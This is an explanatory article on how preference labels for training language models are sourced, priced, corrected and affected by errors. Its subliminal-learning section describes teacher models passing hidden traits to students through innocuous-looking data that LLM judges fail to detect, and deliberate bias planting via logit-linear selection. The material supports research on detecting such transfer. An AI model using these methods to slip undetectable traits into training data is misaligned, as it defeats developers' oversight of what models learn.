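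*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares models' positions in two public rankings. GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. This is weak evidence that it favours itself, since the difference is small and the two rankings also use different questions. But three sizes of Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena. This suggests that a judge might also favour models trained on the output of related models.

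### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues use the term preference leakage for a judge's bias towards models trained on text from the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned a copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers and had the three original models judge these students against one another.

For two students, the leakage score is

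$$\frac{1}{2} \left( \frac{W_1 - \bar{W}_1}{\bar{W}_1} + \frac{W_2 - \bar{W}_2}{\bar{W}_2} \right)$$

where $W_1$ is the first student's win rate according to its own teacher, and $\bar{W}_1$ is the average of that win rate and the one from the other student's teacher. $W_2$ and $\bar{W}_2$ are the same for the second student. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, every average is 50% and the score is 20%.

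The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B. The near-zero result doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges, because two judges with the same biases would also score zero.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that supplied the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini:

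| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model writes the answers and judges | 23.6% |
| Writer is a model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Judge is another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Judge is from an older series of the same family | 2.8% |
| Same model supplies only preference labels, for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is encouraging for developers who use a model only as an annotator. The students had first trained on human-written demonstrations and then wrote the competing answers themselves, so they had less opportunity to copy the judge's style. When developers mixed a teacher's answers with other data, leakage rose with the teacher's share, with no safe threshold.

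The judges didn't need to recognise their students, since their guesses about which answers came from their own student were around chance or worse. But a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had learned something distinctive. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

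Another test checked GPT-4's choices against human verdicts on pairs of answers that included one from a related model. GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the other model. Changing its instructions to counter the bias didn't help. Adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set cut the gap to 7.3 points.

A model trained on GPT-4o's answers may score well when GPT-4o is the judge because it has learned to write like GPT-4o, and a developer could mistake that score for progress. Using an unrelated model as the judge reduces the problem, but only human labels can show whether that model has a different bias.

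### Errors that many models share

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose $m$ annotators score an answer, their individual errors have variance $v$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$v \left( \rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{m} \right)$$

With independent errors, $\rho$ is 0 and ten annotators cut the variance to a tenth of a single annotator's. With a correlation of 0.8, ten annotators cut it only to 82%, and no number of annotators could bring it below 80%. A shared mistake also pushes training in the same direction each time, so it doesn't cancel out as scattered mistakes partly do.

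Language models may well share many mistakes, because they are trained on much the same web text and often on one another's answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that models agreed with each other more than the student annotators did. The researchers used perplexity to determine each model's preference, counting the reply the model could predict more easily as the better one. Some of the high agreement is unsurprising, since they often paired a model with its own fine-tuned version. But Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different companies, also agreed closely, both before and after fine-tuning.

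These models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. When prompted for preferences, as an LLM judge would be, the three larger models gave labels that had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.25 with people's. The models also mostly disagreed with each other on different items from the ones the students disagreed on, so a unanimous panel of models is weak evidence that people would agree.

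None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. When the labels came from perplexity, agreement with people rose with model size, so models larger than these would probably do better.

### Subliminal learning

A biased model can also pass on a trait through data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

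1. An instruction tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

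The student often names the cat, although its training data contains no words about animals. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a student that named the cat 87% of the time. The animals are harmless stand-ins for traits that a developer would want to keep out of a model.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. A simplified version of their argument treats the teacher's trait as a small change $\Delta$ to the parameters that both models started with. Let $J$ describe how small parameter changes affect the outputs on a training prompt. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and a training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

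$$s = \eta \, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \cdot \Delta = \eta \, \lVert J \Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If the student started from different parameters, the argument would no longer apply.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require the teacher and student to share a starting point, but sharing one makes a large difference. They compared students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of pretraining data both differed, the figures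 were 19% and 0.8 points. These models had only 160 million parameters.

Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow the effect. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all the student's parameters instead of a small LoRA adapter. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

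Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that LoRA causes the effect. They tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found the strongest transfer with the smallest adapters. Full fine-tuning produced only 3% on the same 25,800 examples, but transferred the preference with far more data. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a teacher biased by a direct change to its internal activity can pass on the bias without LoRA. The effect therefore seems real but sensitive to training choices. Small adapters, a popular way to save money, can make it stronger.

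### Why reading the data doesn't help

The signal may lie partly in how often the teacher chooses each number, since no single number in the data means "cat". Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones drawn at the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. Students based on Pythia still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference, but those based on OLMo acquired only 5% to 36%, so frequencies don't fully explain the result.

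LLM judges do badly at detecting traces of a teacher model's preferences in the data it generates. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), two prompted models tried to tell an owl-loving teacher model's number sequences from ordinary ones, judging 30 sequences at a time. They scored 0.02 and 0.21 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores this low mean that the models detected some difference but consistently mistook each group for the other. A method that used the probabilities a base model assigns to the numbers scored 0.70.

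Checking that text is accurate doesn't reliably stop teacher models from passing their biases to students either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used teachers biased toward particular animals to paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, then filtered out unfaithful versions. Training on the remaining paraphrases still raised students' preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The increase for owls was not statistically significant.

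An annotator can even pass on a bias without writing any text. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, a teacher scores the pairs in an existing preference dataset:

$$w = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the teacher, $s$ is the instruction that gives it a bias, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers to the prompt $x$. The score is high if the instruction makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A student trained with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the bias, even though every answer and preference was already in the dataset. Because the selection is deliberate, this result doesn't show that an ordinary judge would have the same effect by accident.

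A developer can lower the risk by choosing an annotator with a different base model from the student's, which should also reduce preference leakage. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to write and rank responses for later Claude models, which may be closely related to it. A developer can test the data more directly by training a small student on it and comparing the student's behaviour with a control. Feng and colleagues recommend asking the student about the trait directly and giving it everyday requests. Many of their students named "Qwen" as their favourite animal but brought the teacher's animal into their answers to ordinary questions.

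## What should a fixed labelling budget buy?

A developer with a fixed budget has to compare annotators on price as well as accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels using the same number of pairs for each, but the same money buys far more labels from a model. Banerjee and colleagues therefore fixed the spending and let the number of examples vary.

### The price of an example

They fine-tuned three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on two tasks: giving helpful answers in conversation and summarising Reddit posts.

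The human price comes from an Anthropic red-teaming project of 2022, which paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 examples. That is roughly $1.30 to $1.55 each, and Banerjee and colleagues used $1.30. They priced the synthetic examples from commercial rates for running the models, which gave about $0.010 for a conversation and $0.019 for a summary. Dividing each budget by these prices gives the number of examples it buys:

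| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic conversations | Synthetic summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,150 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Almost all the cost of the synthetic data was for judging. Writing the conversations cost about $16, while having a model vote 32 times on each pair of conversations cost $1,053. On average, 92% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority. One vote per pair would therefore have cut the total cost to about a twentieth and changed about 8% of the labels. The experiment didn't test whether the extra votes were worth the money.

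### Early gains and late gains

Each trained model answered 2,048 test prompts, and another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared its answers with the preferred answers in the test set. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending. More data then made little difference for Llama and Qwen, but Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level. The share of Olmo's answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5% at the same level. Banerjee and colleagues suggest tracking this share during training, because it is easy to measure and a sharp rise is a good reason to run a full evaluation.

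By contrast, models trained on up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's human-labelled preference data, stayed close to their win rates before training. With $13,000 of it, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo didn't.

On summarisation, human data never caught up. Llama's win rate reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Small amounts of human data even made Qwen worse, perhaps because it could already summarise fairly well:

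| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A developer who spent $300 on human summaries for Qwen would have been better off spending nothing.

The synthetic data probably stopped helping because one 8-billion-parameter model generated all of it and one judge model labelled it. After tens of thousands of conversations, another one from the same two models adds little new information.

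The source of the human labels also made a large difference. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from Reddit votes, and models trained on it had lower win rates than before training. Restricting it to a few suitable forums and to pairs with a clear difference in votes didn't fix this. Votes are a poor guide to which of two answers is more helpful, because jokes and widely seen comments also attract them, though they had worked well for choosing good web text in DataComp-LM.

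### Why mixing the two didn't help

Banerjee and colleagues also split $13,000 between the two kinds of data. The ratio of synthetic to human examples is

$$\frac{n_{\text{synthetic}}}{n_{\text{human}}} = \frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{human}}}{c_{\text{synthetic}}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the money spent on human data and each $c$ is the price of one example. Because synthetic conversations are so cheap, they outnumber human examples by about 14 to 1 even when 90% of the money goes to people. The researchers therefore tested splits from 95% to 99%. At 99%, the mixture has about 9,900 human and 12,700 synthetic conversations.

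For every model and task, the mixtures did no better on average than the better single source, and usually did worse. With mixed data, Llama's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons, less than with either source alone.

This result applies to combining two datasets with different prompts and answer styles. It doesn't show what would happen if people labelled some of the same pairs as the judge, or only the pairs that were difficult for the judge.

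### How far to trust the comparison

The price used for human labels is the most obvious weakness. It comes from a project that paid people to attack a model in conversation, which is different work from comparing two summaries. The researchers also used the same price for every human dataset, although the average HelpSteer3 example is nearly six times as long as one of Anthropic's and would probably take longer to label.

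Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per human example and reached the same conclusions. A larger error in the price wouldn't easily reverse them either. If $400 of synthetic data gives about the same helpfulness as 10,000 human examples, the human examples would have to cost 4 cents each to match its cost. The break-even price could be somewhat higher, because the researchers tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, and far fewer than 10,000 human examples may have been enough to match the synthetic data. Expert labels would cost much more than $1.30 each. But all the human datasets in the study are public, so a developer who can use one without changes pays nothing for the labels.

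The synthetic price of a cent per example covers running the models but not the labels that made them useful. Tülu 3, which wrote the conversations, had already been trained on a large collection of demonstrations, and the judge had its own fine-tuning.

The grader's instructions may also explain part of the gap on summarisation. They required a winning summary to be brief and correctly formatted, and models trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average, compared with 92 for those trained on synthetic ones. Preference leakage is less of a concern, because the grader, gpt-oss-20b, comes from a different company than the models that wrote and labelled the synthetic data.

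The helpfulness test may favour synthetic data too. The model that wrote the conversations saw a sample from Anthropic's data as a guide to format and length, and the test prompts come from the same collection. This can't fully explain the synthetic data's results, because Anthropic's own training data did no better at any budget where the researchers tested both.

Two of the researchers checked the grader by labelling 50 comparisons per task themselves. On helpfulness, the grader agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. With 50 comparisons, the 72% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The check also doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes favour one kind of training data, which matters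 most here.

The large advantage of synthetic data at small budgets is probably real, because it appears in all three models and on both tasks. The claim that $13,000 of human data still performs worse than synthetic data on summarisation is much less certain. All the results come from small models trained with LoRA adapters, and a stronger generator might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

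### Sending people the pairs that need them

A developer can also split a single dataset, having a model label most pairs and paying people to label the rest. In 2024, Miranda and colleagues proposed HyPER, a router that decides which pairs should go to people. They trained reward models on many combinations of human and model labels from MultiPref, a dataset in which both had labelled the same pairs. They then fitted a second model to predict a reward model's performance based on the features of the pairs labelled by people. The router uses these predictions to choose the pairs for which a human label should help most.

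The resulting combinations of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This may be because models already label easy prompts well and people also struggle with the hardest ones.

HyPER's success is consistent with the failure of mixtures in the fixed-budget experiment, because HyPER changes who labels a pair but not the text itself. But training the router requires a set of pairs with both human and automated labels, so HyPER makes most sense for a developer who can reuse an existing router or plans to label a lot of data.

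*RLTHF* (2025) finds doubtful labels without such a set. It trains a reward model on a language model's labels, then ranks the pairs by how well the reward model agrees with each label. It automatically flips labels that the reward model strongly disagrees with. Human annotators start with the next pairs in the ranking, whose labels are still unreliable but less safe to flip automatically.

Automatic flipping works best when the mistakes are scattered. Suppose the language model nearly always labels the longer answer as better. The reward model will learn this bias, and the few pairs where the language model rightly chose the shorter answer will look like mistakes. Flipping their labels would make the bias worse.

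### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to guide models in curating a much larger dataset. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People worked only on the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, and models labelled many of those, so people verified at most about 2.5% of the 40 million.

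The first stage ran for eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. A reward model trains on the pairs that language models have labelled, and the researchers test it on the pairs that people have labelled.
2. For each human-labelled pair, a search finds similar pairs in the unchecked data, and more of them if the reward model did badly on the original.
3. Several language models label the new pairs and vote on the result. Their prompts include similar pairs with human labels as examples.
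4. The new labels join the two sets, and the next round begins.

The number of similar pairs in the second step is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \leq 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1 - p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the reward model gets the pair wrong, the search returns eight similar pairs. If it is right with a probability of 0.7, the search returns three, and at 0.95 only one. In this way, one human label on a difficult pair can direct the labelling of several others.

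In the second stage, models checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs. If the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage matched a pair's existing label, the label stayed. Otherwise, language models determined the label. The researchers also trained a reward model on the human-verified pairs alone and used it to filter out labels that didn't match its predictions.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion parameters. The checking was essential to this result, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs in an earlier version of the project didn't improve on the starting model.

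Liu and colleagues also measured the contributions of people and models separately, using only the first round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. When the language models' prompts included similar human-labelled examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than without them.

Synthetic data helped Banerjee and colleagues much more than labels from language models alone helped Liu and colleagues, who saw only a tiny gain, probably because the two groups started with different models. Banerjee and colleagues trained base models that had never learned to answer requests, so even rough examples could teach them a lot. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that had already trained on good preference data, and more AI labels added little.

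A further test compared three ways for people to work:

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and tools for running code | 74.2 |

Human labels made without any help were worth only 0.4 points, so money may be better spent on giving annotators more time and better tools than on buying more labels. The test doesn't settle this, because it doesn't compare the methods at equal cost, and an annotator who looks up every fact must take much longer. Access to language models also makes the labels less independent. The rules allowed annotators to consult a model but not to leave the decision to it.

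Another way to get more from a small set of labels is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, and use it to label new pairs. In the human evaluation in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a model trained on a probe's labels won 76.2% of the time against one trained on 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's data. The result is striking, but the whole evaluation had only 250 comparisons, spread over three setups and two baselines. The winning model was trained with IPO, a relative of DPO, and DPO was more sensitive to the probe's mistakes in the study.

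### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Human labels can also be used to measure a judge's bias, which the corrected DPO loss of Xia and colleagues subtracts during training. A simpler use is to estimate how often people prefer an answer with a safety warning to one without. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the answer with the warning in 68% of them. The judge and a group of people also label another 400 pairs, chosen at random. On these, the judge picks the answer with the warning in 66% of pairs and people pick it in 60%. The judge overstates the preference by 6 points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 62%.

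In general, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{z}_H + \lambda \, (\bar{a}_L - \bar{a}_H)$$

Here $\bar{z}_H$ is the share of the 400 pairs on which people prefer the warning, $\bar{a}_H$ is the share of the same pairs on which the judge prefers it, and $\bar{a}_L$ is the judge's share on the large set. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge counts. With $\lambda = 1$ the formula gives the full correction in the example, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge.

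An estimate from 400 human labels is uncertain, and a judge can make it more or less uncertain. The table gives the standard error (the typical size of the mistake) in percentage points. The good judge disagrees with people on 10% of pairs, and the poor judge disagrees at random on 40%.

| Method | Good judge | Poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only ($\lambda = 0$) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Full correction ($\lambda = 1$) | 1.6 | 3.2 |
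| Best weight | 1.5 | 2.4 |

With the good judge and the full correction, 400 human labels are as informative as about 900 human labels alone. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues used, the 400 human labels and all the judge's labels would cost about $630, while 900 human labels would cost nearly $1,200. With the poor judge, the full correction is worse than ignoring the judge, because subtracting its random mistakes adds noise. The best weight for this judge is about 0.2, and at that weight its labels add almost no information.

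Xia and colleagues use the full correction in their DPO loss. In their analysis, the error from the human sample is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\nu / n}$, where $\nu$ is the share of pairs on which the judge and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. If a better judge cuts disagreement from 40% to 10%, a quarter as many human labels should give about the same error.

They tested the method on summaries by flipping 40% of the human labels at random to imitate a judge, then restoring the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. Ordinary DPO on the mixture of labels won 65.0% of comparisons with reference summaries. The corrected version won 78.8%, and DPO trained on all the correct labels won 80.4%. The gain is impressive, but random flips are unlike the systematic bias that the method is designed to correct. The comparison also leaves out a model trained only on the correctly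 labelled fifth. The table above suggests that such a model could be a strong competitor when the judge makes this many errors.

In a more realistic test on dialogue, a small Qwen model acted as the judge and a larger one provided labels in place of people. The corrected version won 79.1% of comparisons, against 72.3% for the mixture and 83.7% for training on all the larger model's labels. The test used no human labels, so it shows only that the method can bring a weak judge closer to a stronger one.

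Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, estimate the weight from the data, which protects the result from a poor judge. They also ask which human labels to buy. In their setting, two models each guess an answer for free. For a low price, a person says which guess is closer to the truth, and for a higher price, a person supplies the true answer. The spending limit is

$$\rho \, n_{\text{true}} + n_{\text{pref}} \leq B$$

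where $B$ is the budget, a preference costs 1, a true answer costs $\rho$, and the two $n$ terms count how many of each the developer buys. With a budget of 1,000 and true answers at 5 each, one option is 100 true answers and 500 preferences.

Dong and colleagues show that some true answers are essential. Suppose two models rate the politeness of a message at 0.7 and 0.9. If a person prefers the first rating, we learn only that the true value is below 0.8. If the true value is 0.2, both ratings are far too high, and no number of such preferences will show by how much. Whether preferences are also worth buying depends on how much information they add for their price.

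Their method also sends some items to people more often than others, and records each item's probability of selection. An item with a 10% chance of selection then counts ten times as much as one certain to be selected. This weighting matters when routing is combined with a bias correction. If people label only the hardest pairs, the judge will look worse than it is on the whole dataset, and the correction will be too large.

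Dong and colleagues tested the method by using it to estimate how cautious wording relates to the politeness of online requests. They didn't train a language model, so their results support the principle but don't show how much it would improve a finished assistant.

### Which choice suits which developer

Synthetic data is the better purchase when the budget is below about $1,000, the base model can't yet do the task, and existing models do it well. The developer should buy it in small batches and stop when test results level off, which may happen after spending only $100.

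A large human dataset makes sense when the developer can afford thousands of labels and wants training data that is better than the available generator and judge models can produce. Human labels are also safer when those two models are likely to make the same mistakes. The developer should pay for annotator guidelines and tools before buying extra labels, and can run a small trial to check whether a source provides good labels.

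The best use of human labels depends on what kind of errors the automated judge makes. If its errors are concentrated in recognisable kinds of prompt, human annotators should label those prompts. If it is biased in the same direction across all kinds of prompt, they should label a random sample, which can be used to estimate and correct the bias. If the judge is little better than guessing, the money for its labels is better spent on human labels.

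A developer with a $1,000 labelling budget for a household safety assistant might spend $200 on about 19,600 synthetic conversations, $520 on human labels for 400 random pairs, and $280 on a toxicologist to check answers about poisons. Nobody has tested this split, so the developer should keep some of the human-labelled pairs out of training to check whether it worked.

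## What do wrong labels do to the model?

How much wrong labels harm a model depends on their pattern as well as their number. Random mistakes weaken what the model learns, but when mistakes follow a rule, the model learns that rule.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 90% of people would prefer the official advice on cleaning up mercury to the advice to vacuum it up, and a software fault flips a share $e$ of the labels at random. A label can then favour the official advice in two ways. Either the annotator preferred it and the fault left the label alone, or the annotator preferred the vacuum cleaner and the fault flipped the label. If $p$ is the true preference, the labels show

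$$\tilde{p} = (1 - e)\,p + e\,(1 - p) = (1 - 2e)\,p + e$$

With $e = 0.2$, a 90% preference appears as 74%. The distance from an even split is multiplied by $1 - 2e$, so the official advice is still preferred as long as $e$ is below one half.

| Flip rate | Preference in the labels | Reward gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.5 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.0 | 2.8× |
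| 30% | 66% | 0.7 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.3 | 25× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The reward gap is the gap a Bradley-Terry model would fit to the labels. The last column, $1/(1-2e)^2$, is roughly the factor by which errors increase the number of labels needed to find out which of two closely matched answers people prefer. An error rate of 10% multiplies that number by only about 1.6, but going from 30% to 40% quadruples it.

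Collecting more labels doesn't correct systematic errors. Suppose informed people would choose the official advice on cleaning up mercury over advice to vacuum it up 90% of the time. The annotators don't know that vacuuming up mercury is dangerous, so they choose the wrong advice in 60% of those cases, and they never make the opposite mistake. The official advice then gets only 36% of the labels (0.9 × 0.4), however many the annotators produce. A low overall error rate can hide this problem. If 1% of a dataset concerns household chemicals and annotators get half of those labels wrong, the mistakes add only half a percentage point to the overall error rate.

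Most real errors fall somewhere between these extremes, because some examples are harder to label than others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write $\rho(x)$ for the chance that the label on example $x$ is wrong. The average training loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[ (1 - \rho(x)) \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}(x) + \rho(x) \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}(x) \big]$$

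where the two losses measure the model's fit to the right label and to the wrong one. Training lowers the sum, so it also rewards the model for fitting the mistakes. Where $\rho(x)$ is high, the mistakes dominate. A model that goes through the same data many times can also memorise individual wrong labels, even if they follow no pattern.

### Error rates in public datasets

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source tool, to estimate the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one.

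| Dataset | Annotator | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People (Reddit votes) | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These figures are counts of software flags, not results of a human audit. The wide range may also reflect differences in what the labels mean. Pan and colleagues treat each answer as a separate example with its own label. That suits HelpSteer, whose annotators scored every answer separately. In HH-RLHF, annotators compared two replies, so a good reply is labelled the loser if the other one was better. A classifier that reads one reply at a time lacks that comparison and may flag a correct label. The 321,600 examples are about twice the dataset's roughly 161,000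 training pairs, which suggests that the researchers split the pairs. The rate near 50% for the Reddit votes is what one would expect if the classifier could hardly predict them.

Other estimates fall in the middle of this range. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected figures from earlier papers. Preferences differed from a reference, such as an expert's choice, in 19% to 37% of cases for crowd workers, 21% to 37% for reward models and 15% to about 41% for language models. The share of plainly wrong labels is probably lower, since people often disagree about length or style without anyone being mistaken.

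### Flipping labels on purpose

To measure the effect of errors, researchers need a dataset whose true labels they know. Gao and colleagues used the choices of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true labels. A 770-million-parameter T5 language model generated pairs of summaries and pairs of chat replies, and the reward model picked the better one in each pair. They then introduced errors into the labels at rates from 5% to 50% and trained the T5 model on them with DPO. They used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

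The results fit the flip-rate formula well. Below a 30% error rate, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and the trained model did worse than the one it started from only when 50% were wrong. This helps explain why developers get useful models from such unreliable preference data.

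Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: flipping labels at random, making mistakes more likely when two answers had similar scores, and adding random noise to the scores. At the same error rate, all three did about the same damage. None of them consistently favoured one kind of answer, such as longer ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the pattern of errors is unimportant.

Errors in labels also do more harm than errors in the labelled text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, after damaging 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. Label noise meant reversing the sentiment, or replacing the right answer or translation with an unrelated one. Spelling noise meant adding typing errors to about 10% of the input words, and grammar noise meant making substitutions such as "are"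 for "is". The table shows accuracy for sentiment and F1 for question answering, with 40% of the examples damaged.

| Task and model | Clean data | Wrong labels | Spelling errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 7B | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
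| Questions, Qwen2 0.5B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because a passage with a few typing errors is still readable, while an unrelated answer is useless. Some scores also look like the result of chance. Llama 2 scored 52.2 on questions with 30% wrong labels but 73.9 with 40%, and its sentiment accuracy was higher with 30% wrong labels than with clean data. But the overall pattern is clear enough, and it suggests that a developer who can clean only one part of the data should clean the labels.

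The sentiment results also show that the formula becomes unreliable when many labels are wrong. With 40% of the labels reversed, 60% are still correct, so an ideal learner with enough data would lose almost no accuracy, but Llama 2 lost 9 points and Qwen2 nearly 37. With 20% reversed, no model lost more than 4 points.

### Correcting for errors during training

If the developer knows the flip rate, the loss can allow for it. For a pair in which the labelled winner leads by a reward gap of $m$, the corrected loss is

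$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[ (1 - e)\,\sigma(m) + e\,\sigma(-m) \big]$$

The bracketed expression is the flip-rate formula with $\sigma(m)$ in place of $p$. It keeps the loss on any one label from exceeding $-\log e$, or about 1.6 when $e$ is 0.2, whereas the ordinary loss grows without limit when a label contradicts everything else the model has learned. One wrong label therefore can't pull the reward very far.

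This correction assumes that the developer knows the error rate and that it is the same for every pair. Pan and colleagues tested a similar correction on HelpSteer after flipping 20% of the labels. The correction raised the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model explained from 8.7% to only 11.6%.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, allow for annotators with different levels of skill. They model the label that annotator $i$ gives to a text as a mixture of the right answer and a guess:

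$$P(\text{label } y) = \beta_i \, P_{\theta}(y) + \frac{1 - \beta_i}{K}$$

Here $P_{\theta}(y)$ is the model's probability for label $y$, $K$ is the number of possible labels, and $\beta_i$ is the annotator's skill, from 0 to 1. With two labels, this formula is the flip-rate formula with a separate rate for each annotator, since $\beta_i$ equals $1 - 2e$. Training adjusts the skill estimates and the language model together, so nobody has to test the annotators first.

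Suppose an annotator chooses between two labels, and the model gives the chosen label a probability of only 10%. The mixture gives that label a probability of 14% if the annotator's skill is 0.9, and 46% if it is 0.1. Most of the 46% comes from the chance that the annotator guessed, since a guess would produce the label half the time. A small increase in the model's probability for the label lowers the loss about 30 times as much if the skilled annotator chose it than if the unskilled one did.

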